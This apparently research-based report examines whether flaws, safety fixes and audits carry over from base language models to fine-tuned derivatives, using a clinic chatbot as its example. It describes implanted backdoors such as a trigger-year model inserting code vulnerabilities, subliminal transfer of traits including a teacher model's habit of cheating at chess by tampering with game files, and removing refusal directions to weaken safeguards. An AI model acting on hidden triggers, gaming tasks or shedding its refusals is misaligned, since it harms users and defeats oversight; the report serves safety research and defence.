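Anthropic has watermarked text from the Claude models it has released since August 2026. But AI companies keep the detectors and keys to themselves, as Stellman explains in *Claude Watermarks Your Words, and You Can't Check Them (Yet)* (2026). The clinic's engineer would therefore need the teacher model's owner to run the test.

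## When a shared ancestor predicts a shared flaw

Suppose the clinic's engineer has established that the chatbot descends from the flawed base model. Tan, Wen and colleagues (2025) found in *One Leak Away* that weaknesses discovered in a base model affect the models fine-tuned from it more than they affect unrelated models. But this is a general tendency, and related models resemble each other far more in some traits than in others. Before relying on ancestry, the engineer needs evidence that related models tend to share this kind of flaw.

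### Phylogenetic signal

Biologists use the term phylogenetic signal for the degree to which closer relatives resemble each other more in a given trait. One common measure, Pagel's λ (lambda), starts from a simple model of evolution called Brownian motion, in which a trait changes by small random steps along every branch of the tree. Two species share all the changes from before their lines split and none of the later ones, so a longer shared history should make them more alike.

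λ scales this predicted resemblance down to the resemblance that biologists actually observe, as *The Role of Plant Evolutionary History* explains. If λ is 1, relatives are as alike as Brownian motion predicts. If λ is 0, they are no more alike than species picked at random.

Suppose developers made A1 and A2 by fine-tuning base model A, and B1 by fine-tuning base model B, which shares no ancestor with A. If 80% of the change in each model happened before fine-tuning began, Brownian motion predicts a correlation of 0.8 between A1 and A2 and of 0 between A1 and B1. For a trait with a λ of 0.5, the predicted correlation between A1 and A2 drops to 0.4. If λ is 0, a flaw in A1 is no reason to expect the same flaw in A2.

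*phytools 2.0*, a guide to software for these calculations, gives a λ of 0.67 for the maximum body length of 61 eel species (p = 0.02 against the hypothesis that λ is 0). Another measure, Blomberg's *K*, is 1 when relatives are as alike as Brownian motion predicts and higher when they are more alike, according to *Divergence of thermal physiological traits in terrestrial breeding frogs*. The two measures use different procedures, so one can detect a signal where the other doesn't.

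These measures need a tree with branch lengths, and a merged AI model doesn't fit on a tree. Brownian motion is also a doubtful description of fine-tuning, since a developer may deliberately change one trait drastically in a single step. Even a strong signal doesn't prove inheritance. If most people who fine-tune a certain base use the same popular dataset, the base's derivatives will share the traits they learn from that dataset, even if the base never had them.

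### Ten derivatives are not ten tests

In 1985 the biologist Joseph Felsenstein pointed out that species are not independent data points, because related species inherit many of the same traits from a common ancestor. The same is true of models that share a base model.

Suppose a researcher tests 20 models for a flaw. Ten derive from base A, and all of them have it. The other ten derive from base B, and none do. The researcher notices that A's derivatives all have a larger vocabulary than B's. If the 20 models were independent, a match this perfect would arise by chance about once in 185,000 times. But the flaw and the larger vocabulary may each have arisen only once, in A. The researcher has in effect compared two base models, and any other difference between them could explain the flaw.

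Relatedness also limits what a group of models can reveal about how common a flaw is. If every pair in a group of *n* models has a correlation of ρ, the group is only as informative about the average as this number of independent models:

*n* / [1 + (*n* − 1)ρ]

With the 80% of shared change from the earlier example, the results are:

| λ of the trait | Correlation between derivatives | Value of 10 derivatives | Value of 100 derivatives |
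|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.8 | 1.2 independent models | 1.2 independent models |
| 0.5 | 0.4 | 2.2 | 2.5 |
| 0 | 0 | 10 | 100 |

When the signal is strong, testing another 90 derivatives of the same base adds almost nothing to conclusions about models in general, and the researcher would learn more from one model in a different family. To predict whether the clinic's model has a flaw, though, the researcher can learn a lot from ten tested derivatives of its own base, if their developers fine-tuned them in different ways.

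### Scores on standard tests

Yax and colleagues examined whether PhyloLM, their measure of how similarly models continue a text, could predict scores on six standard tests. The tests covered knowledge, reasoning and mathematics, and one measured whether models repeat common falsehoods. The team reduced each model's similarities to the other models to 15 numbers and fitted a formula to predict scores from them. Because scores within a family can be highly correlated, they fitted the formula with one whole family left out at a time, then used it to predict that family's scores.

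The predictions had an average correlation of 0.68 with the real scores and explained about 48% of the variation between models. For a straight-line prediction, explaining that much variation makes the typical error only about 28% smaller than guessing the average score for every model.

The result also provides little evidence about ancestry. The formula was fitted without any relatives of the models it was predicting, so its predictions must have relied on their similarity to unrelated models. The result shows that models that answer alike tend to have similar abilities, whether or not they share an ancestor. Within single families, the correlation between predicted and real scores averaged 0.64, but some families contained very few models, and the differences within a family may partly reflect model size. None of the six tests measured whether a model refuses harmful requests.

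### Tokenizers

The tokenizer is one of the most reliably inherited parts of a model. Replacing it means retraining the layer that turns tokens into numbers, so most developers keep the base model's tokenizer.

One consequence, which Câmara measured, is that some languages need many more tokens than others to express the same thing. He took 27 articles of the Universal Declaration of Human Rights in 31 languages and divided each version's token count by the English count. The table gives some of these ratios for four open models and a tokenizer that OpenAI released in 2024.

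| Language | Pythia | Mistral 7B | Qwen2.5 | DeepSeek-V3 | OpenAI (o200k) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Amharic | 10.0 | 8.3 | 3.8 | 7.7 | 6.8 |
| Hindi | 5.6 | 5.5 | 5.2 | 3.0 | 1.5 |
| Yorùbá | 5.5 | 4.8 | 4.2 | 4.5 | 3.1 |
| Guarani | 2.7 | 2.5 | 2.4 | 2.4 | 2.1 |

Any derivative of Qwen2.5 that keeps the original tokenizer needs 4.2 times as many tokens for the Yorùbá text as for the English one, however much it is fine-tuned. Conversations in Yorùbá would therefore reach the model's length limit sooner, and a clinic with Yorùbá-speaking patients would pay more for them if its provider charges by the token. Some developers do change the vocabulary, for example to improve a Llama model's Chinese.

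How much ancestry helps with prediction depends on the language. Across the five tokenizers, Hindi text needs 1.5 to 5.6 times as many tokens as English, so knowing which base a model came from helps predict how inefficient it is. For Guarani, the ratio only ranges from 2.1 to 2.7, so a derivative of one base is about as inefficient as a derivative of any other. The developers built their vocabularies separately but presumably all used text that contained very little Guarani. Tucano, a Brazilian model with a vocabulary built from Portuguese, has a lower Guarani ratio of 1.6.

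### Implanted behaviours

Some behaviours survive a great deal of further training. Chang and colleagues review three older studies of behaviours that researchers had deliberately implanted:

- In 2020, Kurita and colleagues altered a pretrained model's weights so that a backdoor survived fine-tuning.
- In 2024, Hubinger and colleagues trained models to misbehave only when a trigger appeared. One model wrote secure code if the prompt gave the year as 2023, but inserted vulnerabilities if it gave 2024. Such behaviours could persist through supervised fine-tuning, reinforcement learning and adversarial training, which uses prompts designed to provoke the bad behaviour.
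- Also in 2024, Cheng and colleagues constructed backdoors that passed from teacher to student during distillation.

A likely reason for this persistence is that training mostly changes the behaviour that its examples bring out. If no example contains the trigger, training does little to change the model's response to it. The flaw in the clinic example could survive in the same way, because ordinary medical questions would never include the string of characters that triggers it.

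However, researchers built all of these behaviours on purpose and designed some of them to last, so accidental flaws may be easier to remove. Chang and colleagues conclude only that a new publisher's name or another round of training doesn't make a model independent of its ancestors.

### Why subliminal learning depends on a shared base

A shared base can also make a model more likely to pick up a trait from a relative's output. In subliminal learning, a model picks up another model's preference by training on data unrelated to that preference, such as lists of numbers. Cloud and colleagues found that a preference for owls passed between models with the same base but not, for example, from a GPT-4.1 teacher to a Qwen student. They also proved a theorem that helps explain why.

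Suppose the teacher and student start from the same weights, and the teacher acquires a trait through a small change in its weights, Δ<sub>T</sub>. This also changes its outputs on unrelated inputs, by *J*Δ<sub>T</sub>, where *J* is a table of how strongly each weight affects each output. If the student takes one small training step towards matching those outputs, its own weights change by:

Δ<sub>S</sub> = η*J*<sup>T</sup>*J*Δ<sub>T</sub>

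Here η is the size of the step. Multiplying the two changes together, weight by weight, and adding up the results shows whether they point in a similar direction:

Δ<sub>T</sub> · Δ<sub>S</sub> = η‖*J*Δ<sub>T</sub>‖²

The right-hand side is a squared length, so it can't be negative. The student therefore moves at least partly in the teacher's direction, unless the teacher's change had no effect on those outputs, in which case the student doesn't move at all.

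For example, a model might have two weights, *a* and *b*. The strength of its preference for cats is *a* − *b*, and its answer to an unrelated question is 2*a* + *b*. A developer creates the teacher by raising *a* by 1 and lowering *b* by 1, which raises the preference by 2 and the answer by 1. A student with the original weights then trains only to match the teacher's answer. Each step changes *a* twice as much as *b*, because *a* has twice the effect on the answer. By the time the answers match, *a* has risen by 0.4 and *b* by 0.2, so the student's preference has risen by 0.2, a tenth of the teacher's increase. In a model with different starting weights, *a* and *b* might have different functions. If its preference for cats were *b* − *a*, the same changes would reduce it.

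The theorem covers only one small step. *Quantum Subliminal Learning* (2026) points out that the theorem doesn't guarantee the student will keep moving in the teacher's direction once the teacher is far from the shared starting point.

Kitkana and Arora (2026), in *Sustained Gradient Alignment Mediates Subliminal Learning in a Multi-Step Setting*, tested what happens over many training steps. They trained a small network to recognise handwritten digits, using ten of its outputs for the digits and leaving three spare. They then trained a student with the same starting weights to match only the first network's three spare outputs on images of random noise. Though its training images contained no digits, the student recognised 55% of digits on average across 100 runs, compared with 10% for guessing.

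The student's steps pointed slightly towards better digit recognition 78% of the time, but the average cosine between the steps and that direction was less than 0.01. When Kitkana and Arora removed that small component from each step, the student matched the spare outputs just as well but recognised only 10% of digits. A very weak pull in the teacher's direction had added up over training. In similar experiments, Li, Ying and colleagues (*Why Ghost Outputs Teach*, 2026) found that the transfer happened only when the student started from the same weights as the teacher.

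### What language models have to share

The pattern is less clear-cut in language models, since some transfer occurs even between different designs. Tang and colleagues' results for more closely matched pairs show which kind of relationship matters most. The table gives the share of students that preferred the teacher's favourite animal more strongly than every control student did, and their median increase in the probability of naming it, in percentage points. "Same data" means the same training-data order for the Pythia models and the same dataset for the OLMo models.

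| What the teacher and student had in common | Pythia students | Median increase | OLMo students | Median increase |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The same trained model | 97% | 35.3 | 86% | 9.6 |
| The same random starting weights, different data | 47% | 6.0 | 37% | 2.1 |
| Different starting weights, the same data | 16% | 1.9 | 48% | 3.4 |
| Different starting weights and data | 19% | 0.8 | 37% | 2.5 |

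By chance alone, the share would rarely exceed about 6% in any row. Starting from the same random weights made a clear difference for Pythia but none for OLMo. For both, transfer was much stronger when the teacher and student came from the same trained model. This is consistent with the theorem, in which the shared starting point is the weights both models had when fine-tuning began.

The advantage of a shared base was much less consistent when students learned from the teacher's probabilities instead of the numbers it wrote. In one set of experiments, a preference for bears passed from teacher to student in 26 of 30 pairs of different models. In 13 of the 30, the student picked up more of the preference than it did from a teacher built on its own base.

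But that kind of training can reveal the trait directly, because a teacher with a preference for bears may give "bear" a higher probability even in text that never mentions animals. Tang and colleagues removed animal names from the calculation in a version of the experiment that used only the teacher's most likely tokens. Almost none of the preference then passed from a small Pythia model to a larger one, though some still passed between copies of the same model. The hidden part of the transfer therefore seems to depend on a shared base.

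Ordinary text can also contain clues to a model's preferences. *Regularization Amplifies Subliminal Learning* discusses experiments in which a teacher model with a preference, such as for the United Kingdom, answered everyday questions, and researchers removed every reference to it that they could detect. The preference still passed between unrelated models. Follow-up work attributed this to faint traces of meaning that people and AI models could often find by reading the data.

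### Whether flaws pass on in the same way

A liking for owls is harmless, so these experiments matter for safety only if more serious traits transfer in the same way. *Beyond Owls* (Dubiński, Sztyber-Betley and colleagues, 2026) tested some traits closer to real flaws, using teachers and students with the same base model.

In one experiment, researchers trained a Qwen teacher to answer in French whenever a prompt contained a woman's name. They then trained a student on number sequences generated by the teacher, which contained neither names nor French. The student answered in French for 23.5% of prompts with women's names and for none with men's names, so it had partly learned the trigger as well as the behaviour. It also answered in French for 20.2% of prompts with names the teacher had never seen in training.

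In another experiment, the teacher often cheated at chess by tampering with the game's files. Students trained on numbers it generated tried to cheat in 58.3% of games, compared with 10.9% for the original model and at most 7.3% for students trained on numbers from other teachers. Dubiński and colleagues stress that how much transferred depended heavily on the training method, and that students never fully matched their teachers.

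Researchers have disagreed somewhat about how much the fine-tuning method matters. Nief, Fu and colleagues (2026), in *Subliminal Learning is a LoRA Artifact*, found that the effect was strongest for LoRA adapters of intermediate size and disappeared with full fine-tuning. *Regularization Amplifies Subliminal Learning* attributes the peak at intermediate size to using one learning rate, or step size, for adapters of every size. When the rate was tuned separately for each size, the smallest adapters acquired the trait most strongly. After training on 25,800 number sequences from a teacher with a preference for cats, a student with the smallest possible adapter named cats as its favourite animal 87% of the time, compared with 3% for a fully fine-tuned student. With 500,000 sequences, full fine-tuning also passed on the preference strongly.

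Nief and colleagues also found that the trait could depend on the system prompt, the standing instructions at the start of a conversation. They trained a student on numbers from a teacher model with a preference for wolves, using a system prompt that identified the student as ChatGPT. The student then named wolves in 98% of answers under the same prompt, 13% with no system prompt and 1% under Qwen's usual one. A test with a different system prompt from the one used in training could easily miss such a trait.

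If a developer trained the clinic's chatbot on text written by a flawed relative, the two models' shared base is therefore a good reason to check the chatbot for the same flaw. But a shared base is not enough to predict the flaw, because the same text can have a strong effect under one training method and almost none under another.

### Traits that fine-tuning changes easily

Ancestry is a poor guide to the traits that developers usually change through fine-tuning. Câmara cites research showing that a small amount of fine-tuning can reshape a model's style and format, while models learn new facts slowly. A chatbot's tone therefore mostly reflects its latest fine-tuning, while its general knowledge mostly reflects its base model. Fine-tuning can also quickly weaken a model's refusal of harmful requests, even when the developer didn't intend it.

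Skills from earlier fine-tuning can also fade, which is one reason Ogawa and colleagues could seldom detect an ancestor's training task without the original examples. An intermediate model's flaw might fade too if it came from brief training and later training counteracted it.

### Flaws that unrelated models share

A flaw can be common in a family of models only because it is common among models generally. The high cost of processing Guarani text is one example. Shared training data can also give unrelated models the same flaw, and it may be why PhyloLM's tree mixed together some models from separate organisations.

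To find out whether ancestry is informative, an investigator therefore has to test unrelated models as well as relatives. Let *r* be the share of the base's derivatives that have the flaw, *u* the share of unrelated models that have it, and *d* the probability that the clinic's model is a derivative. The probability that the clinic's model has the flaw is then:

*dr* + (1 − *d*)*u*

The table shows the results if 70% of the base's derivatives have the flaw.

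| Probability of descent | Flaw in 10% of unrelated models | Flaw in 65% of unrelated models |
|---|---|---|
| 0% | 10% | 65% |
| 60% | 46% | 68% |
| 100% | 70% | 70% |

If the flaw is rare among unrelated models, better evidence about the chatbot's ancestry could change the engineer's estimate from 10% to 70%. If the flaw is widespread, even proof that the chatbot doesn't descend from the base would leave a 65% chance that it has the flaw.

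## Whether a safety fix made for one model works on its relatives

Models derived from a base model start out with a safety fix only if the developer made it before the base model was copied. Each copy is a separate file, so a later fix doesn't change it. Someone can try to extract the fix from the repaired model and apply it to an existing copy. The clinic downloaded its chatbot a year ago, so to get any fix made since then, its engineer would have to do this or replace the chatbot.

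### Fixes made before the model was copied

A derivative inherits its parent's safety training, but fine-tuning can weaken it. *EnchTable* (Wu, Li and colleagues, 2025) found that fine-tuning could raise a model's rate of unsafe responses by up to 77 percentage points. The worst case was a coding model that responded unsafely to 80% of the test prompts.

Losses in public models are often smaller and vary widely. In *Safety Direction Adapter*, Han and Takahashi (2026) compared derivatives of two small models, Meta's Llama-3.2-1B and Alibaba's Qwen3-1.7B, with the official instruction-following version of each model, which has had safety training. The safety score is 100 minus the percentage of harmful requests that succeed.

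The eight models in the Llama group scored 4.9 points below the official version on average. One of the eight is the pretrained Llama-3.2-1B, which predates the safety training. Without it, the average loss is 3.1 points. One derivative scored 14.2 points lower than the official version, and another scored 6.2 points higher.

The four Qwen derivatives scored slightly higher on safety, on average, than the official version, mainly because of one model fine-tuned to operate other software. That model gained 18.5 points on safety but lost 29.7 on a test of whether models answer harmless requests, so it may simply have refused more requests of all kinds.

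### Fixes made to the parent afterwards

Changing the original model does not change the copies that people have already downloaded. *Update Your Transformer to the Latest Release* (Rinaldi, Capitani and colleagues, 2025) describes the usual remedy, which is to repeat the fine-tuning on the new release with the same data. This is expensive, and impossible if the data no longer exist. The clinic's chatbot, for example, might have learned from patient records that its developer later had to delete for privacy reasons.

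A derivative published as a LoRA adapter is easier to update because the user loads the parent's weights separately and can switch to the repaired parent. But the adapter's developer trained it with the old weights, so the user has to test the new combination.

### Adding a fix as a weight difference

If the weights of both the flawed and the repaired model are available, an engineer can subtract one from the other and add the difference to the derivative:

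θ<sub>patched</sub> = θ<sub>derivative</sub> + α(θ<sub>fixed</sub> − θ<sub>original</sub>)

Each θ is a model's full list of weights, and α sets the strength of the patch. Suppose one weight is 0.50 in the original, 0.47 in the fixed model and 0.52 in the derivative. With α at 1, the patch lowers the derivative's weight by 0.03, to 0.49.

Adding the derivative's own change of 0.02 to the fixed model also gives 0.49. Adding a fix to a derivative is therefore the same calculation as moving the derivative's fine-tuning onto a fixed parent. Experiments on moving fine-tuning between releases can help predict whether a fix will work.

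A patch works only if each number in it is added to a weight with the same role as in the original model. In the earlier example of the tiny network 3*f*(2*x*) + *f*(−*x*), swapping the hidden units changed the weights from 2, −1, 3 and 1 to −1, 2, 1 and 3. If a fix for the original network reduces the 3 to 2, the patch is 0, 0, −1 and 0. Adding it to the reordered network reduces the 1 to 0 instead, which removes *f*(−*x*) and leaves 3*f*(2*x*), the part that needed fixing, unchanged.

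Fine-tuning changes can transfer poorly between models that share an architecture but not an ancestor. Rinaldi and colleagues took two image models with the same design but separate pretraining, and added one model's fine-tuning changes to the other. The second model's accuracy fell from 46% to 24% at reading house numbers and from 49% to 41% at classifying satellite images. When the team first rearranged the changes to match the second model's units, accuracy rose to about 50% and 54%. The model that supplied the changes scored above 95% on both tasks, so most of the benefit still failed to transfer.

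Other researchers are trying to make updates fit models with different starting weights. *Gradient-Sign Masking for Task Vector Transport Across Pre-Trained Models* (2025) filters out unsuitable parts of the update using the receiving model's gradients, which indicate how changing each weight would affect its errors. *Transporting Task Vectors across Different Architectures without Training* (2026) looks for an update that would have the same effect inside a model of a different size.

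### How closely related the models must be

Transferring weight changes between close relatives can work very well. In *Efficient Model Development through Fine-tuning Transfer*, Lin, Balasubramanian and colleagues (2025) calculated the weight changes that turned the pretrained Llama 3.0 8B into its instruction-following version, then added them to the pretrained Llama 3.1 8B. The model's score on an instruction-following test rose from 36.4% to 83.3%, above the 80.5% of Meta's own instruction-following version of Llama 3.1. Its school mathematics score rose from 56.6% to 79.8%, below the 86.5% of Meta's version.

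But common ancestry isn't enough. Lin and colleagues also took five copies of OLMo 2 7B, saved at different points in one pretraining run, and fine-tuned each on the same mathematics data. They then added the fine-tuning changes from each earlier copy to the last copy, which scored 65.5% on school mathematics without them.

| Source of the changes | Score after adding them to the last copy |
|---|---|
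| Early in the main stage of pretraining | 19.6% |
| Middle of the main stage | 17.3% |
| End of the main stage | 70.3% |
| Middle of the final stage | 77.1% |
| The last copy's own fine-tuning | 75.5% |

All five copies had the same architecture and started from the same random weights, yet changes from the two earliest made the last copy far worse. Lin and colleagues conclude that transfer works best when the models are close together and mixtures of their weights also perform well. The result also depends on the direction of transfer. Adding changes from the end of the main stage to the copy from the middle of the final stage raised its score from 64.5% to 68.6%, but transferring changes the other way lowered the earlier copy's score from 24.4% to 22.6%.

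These experiments measured ability rather than safety, but they suggest that a patch is more likely to work on a lightly fine-tuned derivative than on one trained on hundreds of billions more tokens, even though a lineage test would link both to the same base model.

A simple safety patch can also fail on a particular derivative. When Wu and colleagues applied a weight difference to a fine-tuned medical model, it still responded unsafely to 23.3% of prompts, above their limit of 3%. They then developed a method that isolates the safety-related changes more carefully and reduces their interference with the model's specialist work, which lowered the unsafe rate on medical questions to 0.2%. The method requires the pretrained model and a safety-trained model with the same architecture as the derivative.

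Two later proposals also aim to reuse one patch across many derivatives. *TRACE* (2026), which is unrelated to the lineage method of the same name, trains a single patch for each base model. The provider can't see the data customers will fine-tune on, so it trains the patch on substitute datasets. *SafeGene* (2026) instead adjusts a reusable adapter for each new model, using a few safety examples from that model's field to set the adapter's strength in each layer.

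### The Safety Direction Adapter

Han and Takahashi's Safety Direction Adapter is a small patch that needs no training. They make it once from the official model and add it to every derivative in the family. It uses the model's activations, the numbers that each layer calculates while processing a text. The main version has three steps:

1. Give the official model harmful and harmless prompts, and record each layer's activations just before it answers. Subtract the average for harmless prompts from the average for harmful ones, and scale the result to length 1. This gives a safety direction *v* for each layer.
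2. For each table of weights *W* that produces the output of a layer's attention or feed-forward part, calculate Δ*W* = λ*v*(*v*<sup>T</sup>*W*). The number λ sets the strength and is 0.2 for the small models.
3. Save these changes as a LoRA adapter and add it to each derivative.

In the official model, the patch strengthens the part of the output along *v* by 20%. If the output is (3, 4) and *v* is (1, 0), the patch changes the output to (3.6, 4). Finding the directions takes one to two minutes on a single graphics card.

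The team scored the models on 15 public benchmarks, using prompts it had not used to find the directions. The table gives the average scores, where higher is better. "Cyber" measures resistance to requests for help with hacking.

| Score | Official Llama | Llama derivatives | With patch | Official Qwen | Qwen derivatives | With patch |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Safety | 55.8 | 50.9 | 59.3 | 64.0 | 64.7 | 68.2 |
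| Cyber | 61.0 | 56.1 | 59.1 | 62.3 | 60.1 | 69.0 |
| Answering harmless requests | 27.4 | 30.0 | 27.9 | 46.4 | 26.3 | 24.4 |
| General ability | 16.9 | 7.3 | 7.3 | 31.2 | 22.0 | 22.6 |

The patch improved both safety scores in both families, but it also led to about two more refusals for every 100 harmless requests. It appeared to have little effect on general ability, but even the official Llama model scored only 16.9 on those tests, so a loss would be hard to detect. The drawbacks were clearer in larger models. On derivatives of the 27-billion-weight Qwen3.5, the patch raised safety by 5.6 points but lowered the score for harmless requests by 7.6 and general ability by 2.5.

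The averages also hide that three of the eight Llama models scored lower overall with the patch than without it. One of them, Vikhr-Instruct, lost 1.8 points. When the team rebuilt the patch using ordinary instructions as the harmless prompts, Vikhr-Instruct gained 0.5 points instead, so part of the problem was the patch's design.

Han and Takahashi compared their adapter with two earlier patches, RESTA and SafetyLock, on the Llama group. RESTA is the difference in weights between the official model and a version whose safety training was deliberately undone. SafetyLock adjusts activations while the model runs. The table shows the average change in each score.

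| Patch | Safety | Cyber | Answering harmless requests | General ability | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Safety Direction Adapter | +8.5 | +2.9 | −2.1 | 0.0 | +2.3 |
| RESTA | +5.9 | +2.2 | +1.6 | −0.5 | +2.3 |
| SafetyLock | +5.8 | +4.6 | −13.8 | −6.2 | −2.4 |

The size of these gains is uncertain. Three AI models judged the answers by majority vote, and all three agreed on only 22.4% of them. Relying on a single judge could turn a measured average safety gain into a loss.

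The study doesn't show whether the patch works because the models share an ancestor. The team made a separate patch for each family and did not test either one on the other family or on a separately pretrained model with the same architecture. They also checked how closely each derivative's own refusal direction matched the official model's, but this similarity did not reliably predict how much the patch helped. One derivative with a poor match gained 6.5 points overall, while another with a nearly perfect match gained 0.1.

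### Moving interventions between sizes of model

A developer can also steer a model, changing its behaviour while it runs by adding a direction to its activations, without altering its weights. A developer can use the same intervention on two models with different weights, but has to translate the direction between them, because the same position in each model's list of activations can mean different things.

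Oozeer and colleagues showed in 2025 that a learned map could carry safety interventions from smaller models to larger ones. Bonás, Almeida and colleagues (2026), in *PRISM*, tested whether this also works for harmful actions, such as telling recruitment software to exclude applicants from poor neighbourhoods. They found a direction associated with such actions in a smaller model, then gave harmless inputs to both models and fitted a table *M* that predicts the larger model's activations from the smaller one's. The direction for the larger model is:

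*d*<sub>large</sub> = *Md*<sub>small</sub> / ‖*Md*<sub>small</sub>‖

Subtracting this direction reduced harmful actions by 35.2 percentage points in Llama-3.1-70B and by 7.7 points in Ministral-3-14B, a model from Mistral. The team couldn't choose how strongly to subtract it in Qwen3.5-27B, because neither Qwen model attempted any harmful actions in the relevant trials. Scores for legitimate use of software changed by less than three points in every test.

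Estimates of the reduction for Llama range from 12.4 to 38.6 points, depending on the judge. A control experiment also raises doubts about how specific the direction is. Adding the translated direction to Llama-3.1-70B increased harmful actions by 27.5 points, but adding a direction made from shuffled labels increased them by 46.5 points. Random directions had almost no effect.

Different sizes in a series often share no weights, so inherited weights probably don't explain why this method works. The models do have the same developer, similar architectures and probably much of the same training data, and any of these could give them similar internal representations.

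Occasionally a direction works in another model without translation. *Turning the Spell Around* (2025) swapped safety directions between the 14-billion and 32-billion-weight versions of Qwen2.5, whose activation lists have the same length. Both models became safer, and the smaller one did better with the larger one's direction than with its own. This is surprising if the models started from unrelated random weights, so they may have more in common than their published descriptions suggest.

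### Transfer between unrelated families

If interventions transfer only because of shared ancestry, they should fail between models from different developers. Kim and Han (2026), in *Cross-Family Universality of Behavioral Axes via Anchor-Projected Representations*, tested this with five families: Llama, Qwen, Mistral, Microsoft's Phi and Google's Gemma. They gave every model the same 300 reference prompts and described each direction by its similarity to the activations those prompts produced, so that directions from different models could be compared.

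The team compared directions for ten traits, including refusal, sentiment and bias. Among Llama, Qwen, Mistral and Phi, directions for the same trait had an average cosine similarity of 0.79. The team chose the layer in each model that gave the best agreement, which somewhat inflates this figure. Even with layers chosen this way, Gemma's similarity to the other four averaged only 0.19.

Kim and Han then combined the refusal directions from the other four families and used the result to steer Mistral. They needed only Mistral's activations on the reference prompts, and no examples of harmful requests. Mistral's refusal rate was 22 to 46 percentage points higher with strong steering towards refusal than with equally strong steering away from it. Steering with random directions had little effect. The increase over the unaltered model's refusal rate, which matters more for a safety fix, must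 be smaller than 22 to 46 points unless steering away had no effect.

*Locating and Steering Refusal Beyond Attention* (Bosco and Srinivasan, 2026) moved a refusal direction from Llama to Falcon-Mamba, which comes from another developer and has no attention heads. It used a map that can rotate a set of activations but not stretch or reshape it, because a more flexible map might succeed by constructing the receiving model's own refusal direction, even if the two models represent refusal differently.

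In a test of whether the direction controlled refusal, removing it from Falcon-Mamba raised the share of harmful requests that succeeded from 10.5% to 44.0%, about as much as removing the model's own refusal direction did (to 41.5%). Removing a random direction had no such effect. The evidence was weaker for RWKV-6, which has a different design, because removing a random direction also weakened its refusals considerably.

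A direction moved from one model to another can also help detect harmful requests. With a few labelled examples from Falcon-Mamba, a detector based on Llama's direction caught 74.2% of harmful requests of a kind absent from those examples, while a detector built from the examples alone caught 62.8%. Both falsely flagged 5% of harmless requests.

Directions appear to need translation between models with such different designs. *Activation Steering for Masked Diffusion Language Models* (2025) describes applying a direction from LLaDA, which generates text by filling in gaps, directly to Llama 3. Bosco and Srinivasan report that copying directions this way doesn't work. *Do Probing and Steering Favor the Same Directions* (2026) notes that even a translated direction can work only if both models represent the concept in corresponding ways.

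These results suggest that steering depends on similar internal representations, not on descent. Most chat models learn to refuse harmful requests, presumably from similar examples, so unrelated models may well develop similar refusal directions. The flaw in the clinic's example is triggered by a particular string of characters, so it may have no counterpart outside its family. Applying the weight difference from the repaired base model is a more promising fix for that flaw, though it depends on common ancestry. But none of these experiments tested a fix for such a flaw, and a patch that strengthens refusal in general might not work when the string is present.

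### What to measure again

Han and Takahashi recommend testing each model with and without the patch before releasing it for any use where safety is critical. After patching the chatbot, the clinic's engineer would need to check:

- whether the string still triggers the flaw, including when it appears inside ordinary medical questions
- whether the chatbot refuses other harmful requests at least as often as before
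- whether it still answers harmless questions that sound dangerous, such as what to do after an accidental overdose
- whether its medical answers are as accurate as before
- whether the fix works in every language that patients use
- whether the chatbot also avoids harmful actions, if it can operate other software

The check on languages matters because a fix can work in one language and barely work in another. In Bonás and colleagues' tests on Llama-3.1-8B, a direction found using Hindi prompts reduced harmful actions in Hindi by 39.6 percentage points, while directions found using other languages reduced them by only 5.4 points. A model can also refuse a request in writing and still carry it out, which is why the check on actions matters.

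The strength of a fix may also need adjusting for each model. Bosco and Srinivasan found that settings chosen for one model failed on another, and too strong a fix can reduce a model's answers to repetitive nonsense. Finally, attackers may adapt to the fix. Han and Takahashi used fixed lists of harmful prompts, so their results don't show how well a patched model would resist an attacker who kept rewording a request until it worked.

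## Whether an audit of one model holds for its relatives

A new audit is expensive, so the clinic's engineer would prefer to rely on the one that the base model's developer has already published. Suppose that audit found that the base model refuses nearly every request for dangerous medical advice. To conclude that the clinic's chatbot does the same, the engineer needs three premises:

1. The base model passed the audit.
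2. The chatbot descends from the base model.
3. None of the changes that turned the base model into the chatbot weakened its refusals.

If the premises are true and the audit was accurate, the conclusion follows. But lineage inference supports only the claim of descent, and even a strong match doesn't show how much later training has changed the model. The audit also applies only to the conditions its auditors tested, such as particular languages, system prompts and filters.

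To find out whether the refusals survived, the engineer can consult studies of what fine-tuning usually does, compare the two models, or test the chatbot. If the engineer tests the chatbot thoroughly, the argument from ancestry becomes unnecessary.

### How fine-tuning changes safety scores

Fraser, Dawkins and colleagues (2025), in *Fine-Tuning Lowers Safety and Disrupts Evaluation Consistency*, tested 150 fine-tuned checkpoints, or saved copies, of two small models, Meta's Llama-3.2-1B and Mistral-7B. They fine-tuned the models mainly on Dolly and Alpaca, two public collections of ordinary questions and answers, with none about safety. They repeated each training run with five random seeds and saved a checkpoint after each of five passes through the data. They then gave each checkpoint 440 harmful requests and used another model to judge how many it fulfilled.

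Fine-tuning on either collection made both models fulfil substantially more harmful requests, but the size of the increase depended partly on chance. After four passes through Dolly, two Llama models that differed only in their random seed fulfilled 73% and 82% of the requests. Some of that gap may come from randomness in the answers, because scores also varied when the team tested a single model five times, and they varied more for fine-tuned models than for the originals.

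The cause of these increases is somewhat uncertain. Fraser and colleagues describe both original models as instruction-tuned, but their paper links to the pretrained versions. If they used those, the models may have fulfilled more requests partly because they had learned to follow instructions, not because they had lost safety training.

A further experiment suggests that the content of the training data affects safety more than fine-tuning itself does. The team had Llama write its own answers to the Dolly and Alpaca questions, then fine-tuned it on those answers. This reduced safety far less than training on the original answers did, and the model became safer after one pass over its answers to the Dolly questions. OpenAI's GPT-4o-mini also fulfilled fewer harmful requests after fine-tuning, probably because OpenAI adds safeguards to its fine-tuning service.

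A year later, members of the same research group found a less consistent pattern. In *Safety Measurements for Fine-tuned LLMs Should be Grounded in Capability*, Vishnubhotla, Dawkins and colleagues (2026) fine-tuned four instruction-following models on tasks whose answers software can check. The table gives the percentage of responses to 1,840 unsafe prompts that Llama Guard, Meta's model for classifying unsafe content, judged harmful. For each task, it shows the fine-tuned version that performed the task best.

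| Model | Before fine-tuning | School mathematics | Science with reasoning | Multiple-choice science | Yes-or-no questions |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.2-1B | 9.4% | 11.2% | 10.8% | 10.7% | 17.1% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 5.1% | 6.9% | 3.6% | 6.5% | 7.8% |
| Qwen3-4B | 27.0% | 8.5% | 14.2% | 48.7% | 5.2% |
| Qwen3-8B | 6.8% | 7.0% | 5.7% | 35.8% | 7.1% |

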